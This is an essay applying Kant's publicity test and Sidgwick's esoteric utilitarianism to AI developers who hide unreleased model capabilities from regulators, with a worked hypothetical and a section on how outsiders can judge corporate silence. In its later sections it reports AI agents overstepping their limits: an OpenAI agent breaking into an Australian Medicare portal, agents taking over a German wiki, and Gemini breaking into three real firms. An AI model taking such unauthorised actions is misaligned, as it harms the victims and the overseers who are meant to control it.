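The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that "grim necessity" might sometimes justify hiding the budget for a new weapon. Benjamin (2017), in *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, observes that Fuller was describing a temporary exception for emergencies, and that the Manhattan Project fitted it well. A company that hides a model from regulators in peacetime doesn't fit it, because no president has asked for the secrecy and there is no war whose end would make it unnecessary.

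### Keeping people from objecting in time

Suppose a developer's unreleased models could break into hospital networks, and its policy is: "We hide these models' capabilities from officials and the public so that people entitled to object can't do so in time to make a difference."

If the developer published this policy, hospitals would realise that they couldn't tell from its silence whether they were safe. Officials would realise this too, and each group would know that the other knew. Officials could demand to inspect the models, and customers could refuse to sign contracts until someone had inspected them. Even a brief delay would mean that the objections had made a difference, so the policy is self-defeating, which is the first of Kant's signs of injustice.

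Luban's condition doesn't rescue it, because the maxim itself describes the people who would frustrate it as entitled to object.

The maxim would also arouse universal opposition, at least among reasonable people. Even a shareholder who likes it today has reason to object, because the developer is claiming the power to decide whose objections it will avoid, and she can't be sure that hers will never be among them. Her mother might be a patient in one of the hospitals, or she might one day want to object to how the directors treat shareholders. Reasonable people can accept losing an argument, but they have no reason to accept a rule that lets the other side prevent the argument whenever it expects to lose. We can therefore foresee their opposition without knowing who they are, as Kant's second sign requires.

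A company would instead say that its policy is meant to avoid panic or a badly drafted law, and people who panic or draft bad laws may not have good grounds for what they do.

### Panic and bad laws

Avoiding panic can be a good reason for secrecy if the panic itself would do the damage. A central bank that lends to a sound bank may keep that bank's name secret for a while, because customers who heard about the loan might rush to withdraw their savings and ruin the bank. The central bank can say openly that it follows this practice. Savers have reason to approve, since the secrecy protects their money, and the officials who supervise the bank know about the loan.

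An AI developer could be in a similar position if its model can break into a bank's network and the bank needs time for repairs. That is a reason to delay the news, but not to hide the danger from the regulator. It also doesn't apply to the more ordinary fear that people will be angry with the company. A customer who cancels her subscription because she dislikes what the developer is building isn't panicking. She may have misunderstood the model. If everyone who objected had misunderstood it, their objections wouldn't show injustice, just as donors' distrust of a complicated kidney formula wouldn't. But the developer can't assume this, because some of its critics probably understand the model very well.

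Fear of bad laws is harder to dismiss, because legislatures do pass them. Suppose a developer has a model that is excellent at designing medicines, and the company's directors expect lawmakers to ban all such models after a week of alarming headlines. The directors may be right that people would die because of a ban. But the lawmakers would be trying to stop people from designing poisons, so their reasons would be at least partly justifiable even if the law was clumsy. The directors can oppose the law openly by publishing their evidence, testifying or going to court. A haulage company that thinks the speed limit for lorries is too low may campaign to raise it, but it may not tamper with the devices that record its lorries' speed.

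A developer may fear a law mainly because rivals abroad wouldn't have to obey it. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed that the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither has to worry about the other racing ahead. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal. Officials would find it hard to negotiate such a deal if companies hid from them how advanced the models were.

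In *Logically Private Laws*, MacIntosh (2018) defends a view closer to what the directors want. He argues that some laws can do good only if the public doesn't know about them. Suppose one arrangement would be best for everyone, but some people are too ignorant to see this and others are too weak-willed to do their part. If these people would wreck the arrangement once they knew about it, he thinks leaders should set it up secretly.

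MacIntosh's mildest example comes from Canada, where he says party leaders have long had a little-known pact never to let anyone propose a law restoring the death penalty. The issue tends to come up after a horrible crime, and the leaders think a law passed at such a time wouldn't express what Canadians really want. Even for someone who agrees with them, the pact is uncomfortable, because a Canadian who has long supported the death penalty for carefully considered reasons may never find out why no party takes up her cause. Still, she can vote against those leaders for other reasons, and MacIntosh suggests that elected representatives could oversee secret laws. Directors who hide a model from legislators prevent that kind of oversight.

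### Sidgwick's secret doctrine

Henry Sidgwick offers the directors a better argument. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argues that an action may be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains this by comparing lying with celibacy. Either would be terrible if everyone did it. Society can safely say that anyone may be celibate, because most people will want to marry anyway, but not that anyone may lie, because people would become less reluctant to lie if they believed it was allowed. So if a few lies do more good than harm, a utilitarian should want the liars to keep quiet about them.

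Sidgwick then applies the same reasoning to his own argument. Most people believe that secrecy doesn't make a bad action good, and he sees strong utilitarian reasons for leaving them with this belief (the passage is reproduced in a Pomona College course handout, *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, 2006). The opinion that secrecy can make an action right should, he concludes, "itself be kept comparatively secret". People who heard it might misunderstand which lies it allowed, or spend too long calculating.

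Suppose the directors with the medicine-designing model estimate that hiding it for two years will let them finish a treatment that saves 100,000 lives. On Sidgwick's view, it may be right to hide the model if they can keep it secret. They also shouldn't announce that developers may hide models to avoid bad laws, because careless developers would use this as an excuse to hide dangerous ones. Perhaps they should keep telling the public that developers ought to be open. The argument is more troubling because it doesn't require the directors to be greedy or cynical.

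Utilitarians still defend views like Sidgwick's. Two of them, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, attacked Brad Hooker's publicity requirement for moral rules, and he replied in *Publicity in morality*.

David Luban thinks Sidgwick's position is worse than Government House utilitarianism, named after the residence of British colonial governors, in which an enlightened few follow utilitarian principles and leave everyone else with simpler ones. Luban calls Sidgwick's version "conspiratorial utilitarianism" because the few also hide the fact that they have suppressed the doctrine. People under a colonial governor might at least suspect that he had principles he didn't share with them. The public would have less reason to suspect the directors of this, because it would hear them praising openness.

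### The Kantian reply

It is hard to show that Sidgwick's doctrine fails Kant's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it might pass if a utilitarian words the maxim as "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal". An ideal public would probably find utilitarianism plausible enough not to reject this unanimously. But nobody could learn from that wording what the directors are doing. A more honest version would be: "We hide models from lawmakers when we expect them to pass bad laws, and we tell the public that developers shouldn't do this." Anyone who read it would stop believing the directors' public statements, and lawmakers would have good grounds for investigating them.

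This won't persuade a utilitarian who never accepted that policies have to survive publicity. A more persuasive point may be that, on Sidgwick's own view, the directors' secrecy is right only if their estimate is right, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking it. The treatment might save 10,000 lives rather than 100,000, or the directors might not have noticed that the model can also design poisons. Sidgwick worried about leaving complicated calculations to ordinary people, but directors in a race are also short of time, and they stand to make a great deal of money if the calculation favours secrecy.

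The doctrine also makes it harder for people to rely on one another. Sidgwick thought secrecy was necessary only because most people aren't enlightened utilitarians. In *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation*, Piper reads him as holding that if everyone justified their actions by utility, anyone who did so properly could expect the others to agree. But according to the encyclopedia, Piper argues that even these people might have utilitarian reasons for secrecy. They would all know that anyone might break a promise whenever they calculated that doing so would increase utility, so they would find it hard to plan anything together. A hospital would have the same trouble relying on the assurances of a developer it suspected of following Sidgwick.

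Sidgwick's followers can reply that the developer should therefore hide its doctrine better. But this reply works only if the secret lasts, and large secrets often don't. The Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 leaks despite wartime censorship. Suppose hiding the model does 10 units of good if the secret lasts, but 30 units of harm if it leaks, because angry lawmakers pass a much worse law. Hiding it then does more good than harm on average only if the chance of a leak is below 25%. A company with thousands of employees, some of whom talk to reporters, can't easily be sure of that.

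These replies don't show that Sidgwick is wrong in every case. If the directors could save 100,000 lives and nobody would ever find out, a Kantian who tells them to disclose the model has to accept that people may die. She can answer that the public has a right to a say in the risks it runs, even when the directors know better. In practice, directors will rarely know they are in such a case, so even a utilitarian should usually tell them not to act on Sidgwick's argument.

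### A government that would misuse the model

Sometimes a developer has better reasons to fear intervention. Suppose its government imprisons critics, many of whom write anonymously. The developer discovers that its unreleased model can identify an anonymous author from a few paragraphs. If the police learned of this, they would seize the model and use it to arrest hundreds of people.

The developer's policy might be: "We hide this ability from the government so that the police can't use it to find and imprison critics. We warn the writers, through groups we trust, that their style could give them away." If the developer published this, the police would search its offices. The policy therefore fails the plain test, but under Luban's condition this failure doesn't count, because the police want to punish people for speaking and have no morally justifiable grounds for obstructing the policy.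 A reasonable public wouldn't oppose the policy, since it protects the writers without leaving anyone else in danger.

The policy passes only because of what it hides and from whom. It wouldn't justify keeping the writers ignorant, or hiding from hospitals that the model could also break into their networks. It probably wouldn't justify keeping the model for long, because the police might find it anyway. A developer that really feared for the writers would remove the ability if it could, or delete the weights. If the developer kept improving the model and selling products based on it, the writers' freedom would depend on the developer's security.

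Many governments are harder to judge than this one. A state may have both a health ministry that would use news of a model to protect hospitals and a police force that would use the model to spy on journalists. The ministry would be justified in thwarting the secrecy, so the developer can't hide the model from the whole state just because it has good reason to hide it from the police. It should tell the ministry about the danger to hospitals if it can do so without giving the police access to the model.

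Some readers of Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* wanted to apply a similar exception to the United States. One commenter hoped that a company about to win the race to AGI would withhold it from the executive branch, if only for the last week or two, and make some of the final decisions itself. Another argued that whoever chooses a superhuman system's goals has the power, so keeping the president out would leave the power with the developers. A developer that hides AGI keeps this power for itself, unlike one that hides a way of identifying anonymous writers and then deletes it so that no one can use it. The public has no more reason to trust an unelected company with AGI than an elected president.

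### Who decides that the government is dangerous

Every developer can tell itself that its government would do something terrible with its model. Suppose 20 developers consider hiding models for this reason. Two of them have repressive governments and recognise this. Six of the other 18 also persuade themselves that their governments are repressive, perhaps because inspections are expensive and embarrassing. Eight developers then hide their models, and six of the eight are wrong. The figures are invented, but they show why a director's sincere conviction isn't enough, since the directors of all eight developers may be equally sincere.

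The Manhattan Project's spies show the danger of this kind of secrecy. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay points out that some of the project's scientists wanted to prevent any one country from dictating to everyone else. Their aim was not obviously bad, but they pursued it by helping to give Stalin the bomb, and nobody outside their small circle had a chance to tell them what was wrong with the idea.

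MacIntosh says a student from Iran suggested to him that whether secret laws are good depends on the country's character. The same is surely true of hiding a model from a government, but a company is badly placed to judge the character of a government that is about to regulate it. We can't leave the decision to the government either, because a repressive one is unlikely to admit that it is repressive.

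Following Sissela Bok's advice to consult people of all allegiances, the developer could show its evidence in confidence to an independent judge or, if its country has none, to human rights lawyers abroad. The evidence would have to be more specific than a dislike of the governing party. It might include a record of arrests or an order for another company to identify its users. The developer should also consult someone who would speak for the people its secrecy might endanger, such as the hospitals, because human rights lawyers may think only about the police.

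A developer in a country with free courts and newspapers should rarely need this exception. It can publish a rule that it won't help any government track down that government's critics, without revealing whether it has a model that could. If officials try to seize such a model, it can challenge them in court and tell the public. Kokotajlo's prediction about the White House suggests that secrecy might make abuse easier, because a president who secretly shares control of a powerful model has fewer people to stop him. A developer that fears its president may therefore protect people better by telling the legislature, the courts and the press than by keeping the secret.

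## Testing a company's silence from outside

In the invented examples so far, we mostly knew why the developer was keeping its secret. A journalist, a legislator or an ordinary employee sees only what a real company does. They can still apply the publicity test, but first they have to work out which policy would best explain the company's behaviour, and they may have to change their minds when they learn more.

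### Evidence of the real maxim

Outsiders can learn a lot about why a company is concealing a capability by finding out whom it has told. A developer that fears only thieves or rivals can confide in a regulator. One that wants to avoid intervention has to keep officials ignorant, though it can safely tell people who will profit from its silence.

A company that wants investors' money has to tell them how it expects to succeed. In September 2026 investors were reading a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that 80 of the draft's 261 pages were about the risks of the technology. In the public version, which followed in late October, Anthropic acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them,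 according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

If a company told investors this while telling legislators that AI made little difference to its research, fear of theft couldn't explain the contrast. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done that, since it had already said publicly that Claude led 26% of its research. A prospectus is also a limited guide to what a company's unreleased models can do now, because its list of risks describes what could go wrong. An expert on share offerings told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

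An outsider can also ask when the secrecy will end. A company can say "We will publish the results by March" without helping a thief, so if it won't name even a date for review, it can't easily cite security as the reason. It may not have thought about when to end the secrecy, which is a good reason for a legislator to ask.

It also matters whether staff may speak, and to whom. A ban on telling reporters about a training method fits a policy of guarding methods, but a ban on telling a regulator that a model is dangerous doesn't. Outsiders can rarely read the rules. According to *AI Companies*, by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, only one of the six developers it looked at, OpenAI, had published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so after revelations about clauses that stopped people from disparaging the company. None of the six published the outcomes of complaints.

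AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets. If so, competition doesn't explain why the other five kept theirs private, though habit or cautious lawyers might. AIWI also notes that it grades only openness, and a published policy can still protect people poorly. One employee told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences".

The employees who spoke to Axios about unreleased models did so anonymously. They may have feared reprisals, or they may have been breaking a reasonable promise of confidentiality. International Business Times reports that some of them feared their leaders would put profits before safety. They are closer to the decisions than a reporter is, but their fear of what leaders might do isn't evidence of what those leaders have decided.

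Finally, outsiders can check whether the company spoke before or after the press did. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and Reuters reported that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. We learn more from such a choice than from a late disclosure, because somebody considered disclosure and rejected it, but we still don't learn why. OpenAI later said that the wiki activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

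### Two late disclosures in 2026

OpenAI and Google each disclosed an AI break-in late in 2026, and the two cases show how little we can learn from dates alone. Both disclosures covered something a model had already done rather than its level of capability.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from messages a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tip-offs from the public.

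A suspicious reader could conclude that OpenAI told Australia only under pressure. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, when it was still 9 September in the United States. Senator Richard Blumenthal's letter to Sam Altman (2026) has that same date. Blumenthal was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misbehaviour. The story of the German wiki had also just come out.

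But OpenAI was reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, so it may have finished its checks that week by coincidence. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that nobody might have discovered the breach without the email, which counts against OpenAI having meant to hide it permanently.

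Kwon gave a different reason for OpenAI not going straight to ministers. He said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI reported a later breach to New South Wales within 48 hours, which shows how fast it could act, but by then it was under public scrutiny.

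The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach for nine days. Nobody would infer from those dates that the agency was hiding the breach from the prime minister, but a secretive organisation can leave much the same record as a slow one.

Even so, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, could object to the delay without proving why OpenAI waited. He said he was deeply disappointed by it, Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). For those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw in the portal and Services Australia didn't.

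Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies in May during a hacking exercise run by the security firm Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one and that the model had internet access by mistake. The model guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found online in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

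Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google didn't disclose them publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. This looks worse than OpenAI's email, which no reporter prompted. But Sabin reports that Google had contacted the affected companies, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that it notified authorities. Neither gives a date. The date of the public disclosure doesn't show whether Google contacted the companies in early August, which would mean it treated its model's victims better than OpenAI did, or waited until the Journal called, which would mean it treated them worse.

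Google gave a reason for its silence, so we can infer more about its maxim. It said the break-ins didn't warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. We could write its maxim as "When our models break into a company's systems, we tell the company, but we don't tell the public if we judge that the break-in did no harm."

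Google has more or less announced this policy already, and announcing it hasn't defeated it. The comparison with bug hunters is poor, though, because companies invite bug hunters and none of these three had invited Gemini. The maxim also lets Google decide whether it has done any harm. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, objected that models were exceeding their bounds and carrying out real attacks. People can hardly judge how common this is if they hear only about the attacks that do damage.

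Hidden capabilities are harder to detect than hidden incidents. An incident happens on a particular day and has a victim, who may find traces of it. A model that can break into hospital computer systems may go months without doing so, and its developer may discover the ability gradually. So a company's good record of reporting incidents is only weak evidence that it is open about its models' capabilities.

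### A complete case

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model called Wren. It does 40% of the company's research, and progress is now twice as fast as before. In tests, Wren broke into copies of the networks that many hospitals use. It has internet access while it works. The company's best public product is seven months behind Wren. Fifty-five employees, three directors and two investors know all this, but no official does. The company has never promised to report such a model.

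One of the employees tells a journalist these facts but doesn't know why the directors are silent. The journalist realizes that if progress was twice as fast throughout the seven-month gap, the company has done 14 months' work at its old pace, so anyone judging by the public product will badly underestimate Wren.

She writes down three policies that the company might be following or could adopt:

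- The publishing policy: "We publish what our unreleased models can do and how much they speed up our research. We withhold the weights and methods so that nobody can steal or copy the models, and we review this every year. Until then, other researchers can't build on our work."
- The 90-day policy: "We withhold everything about a new model for 90 days so that we can check our results. People in danger may have to wait that long to hear about it. An outside auditor sees everything from the first day and can warn them sooner." The company publishes this rule.
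- The lead policy: "We withhold everything from rivals, officials and the public until rivals can't catch up, so that nobody can contest our lead. Hospitals may hear about dangers too late to prepare."

| Step | Publishing policy | 90-day policy | Lead policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the principle apply? | Yes. Wren puts patients' safety at stake. | Yes, because of the patients. | Yes, because of the patients. |
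| What would people do if they knew the policy? | Rivals would go on trying to copy the methods. | Some hospitals would object to the wait. | Officials would demand an inspection, and rivals would hurry. |
| Would this defeat the policy? | No. | No. The company could still check its results. | Yes. People would contest the lead in time. |
| Do they have justifiable grounds? | Rivals don't. | Hospitals do, but the auditor can warn them. | Officials do, because they are protecting patients. |
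| Could the rule of secrecy be public? | Yes. | Yes. The company has published it. | No. |
| Result | Passes | Passes, if the auditor is independent | Fails |

The lead policy fails because of the officials. If rivals were the only ones to react, we would generally disregard the defeat under Luban's condition. The policy also has no real end date. Suppose the company is ahead by six months of research at the old pace, and the directors think 18 months would put it out of reach. At double speed, it gains one month on its rivals every month, so the secrecy would last a year. If the rivals double their speed too, the lead stays at six months, so the secrecy never ends.

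OpenAI did something similar to the publishing policy when it published its perplexity scores and kept its methods secret. People who study AI risk from outside found the scores useful. thezvi reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, called OpenAI's recent disclosures "amazingly valuable to the public". Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

The 90-day policy is stricter than the rule OpenAI announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company, so it could delay disclosing a breach like the one at Medicare indefinitely.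 OpenAI's own teams also decide what to disclose. The 90-day policy needs an outside auditor because, as Peter Wildeford complained in Transformer in 2025, AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

The auditor must also be able to speak early. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes Kwon as saying OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A hospital doesn't need the developer's finished results to start checking its own network.

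The journalist still doesn't know which policy the company is following. She can ask whether it has a rule for how long it withholds test results, and ask who outside the company sees them. A company with the 90-day policy can point to its published rule, and a company about to publish can say when it will do so. A company with the lead policy has to refuse to answer or lie.

A refusal wouldn't prove that the company has the lead policy, since some companies refuse to answer anything. The fact that two investors know about Wren and no official does wouldn't prove it either, because the directors may have told the investors only to raise money. The journalist can fairly write that the silence fits a policy that would be unjust and that the company declined to describe any other, but not that the company is hiding Wren to escape the officials.

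### Changing one fact at a time

If Wren ran on an isolated computer and couldn't harm anyone, the lead policy would leave no hospital exposed, and the publicity principle probably wouldn't apply. The journalist would have a good business story but no evidence of injustice.

Suppose Wren is as dangerous as before, but one of the 60 people is a health official who can inspect it and warn hospitals. The company is no longer hiding the danger from everyone who could act on it, so the lead policy would have to be rewritten as a policy of hiding the lead from rivals and the public. That policy would be much easier to defend, although a rival shut out of the market for good might still have a complaint. Adding 600 more employees wouldn't have the same effect, because none of them would be able to protect the hospitals.

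A promise can change whether the 90-day policy passes. If the company had promised a government to report models like Wren at once, while privately planning to wait 90 days, it would be acting like Kant's promise-breaking ruler. The publishing policy would still pass if the company published promptly.

Every answer in the table would stay the same if Wren's share of the research were 20% or 80% instead of 40%. The speed of progress matters more because it affects how much a delay can hide. At double the old speed, a 90-day delay conceals about six months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old speed, it would conceal two and a half years' worth, and a reasonable public would probably want a much shorter delay.

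The length of the gap between Wren and the public product also matters. If it were a week instead of seven months, hospitals could test their networks with a model almost as good as Wren, and the lead policy would leave them far less exposed. Even then, the company could be hiding how fast it was improving.

Finally, suppose the auditor has to stay silent for the full 90 days. Publicity still wouldn't defeat the policy, but only because hospitals have no power to stop the developer. A reasonable public would side with the hospitals. If the developer could also extend the 90 days whenever it liked, outsiders would struggle to tell the 90-day policy from the lead policy.

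### Where two careful users could disagree

Two people could agree on all these facts and still reach different verdicts. One may say that the harmless version of Wren puts nobody's rights at stake, so the company can keep quiet. The other may reply that a company whose progress has doubled will probably have a dangerous model soon, and that officials will have half as long to prepare for it. The principle covers dangers that a company could readily discover, but it isn't obvious whether these include the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet.

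They could also disagree about the 90 days. A hospital manager may want a warning on the first day, even if it might be wrong. An engineer at the company may worry that after two false alarms the hospitals will ignore the third warning, which could be correct. Both are thinking about patients' safety, and we can't use Kant's principle to decide whether the right number is 90, 30 or 5.

Two people can also disagree about what the evidence shows of the company's motive. One may think it told two investors and no officials because it was following the lead policy, while the other sees ordinary fundraising. They would then write different maxims and get different results. The company's later conduct may help them decide. If it publishes Wren's abilities next month, the suspicious reading was probably wrong. If after a year it has told 20 more investors but still no officials, fundraising explains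 the disclosures to investors but not the decision to keep officials uninformed.
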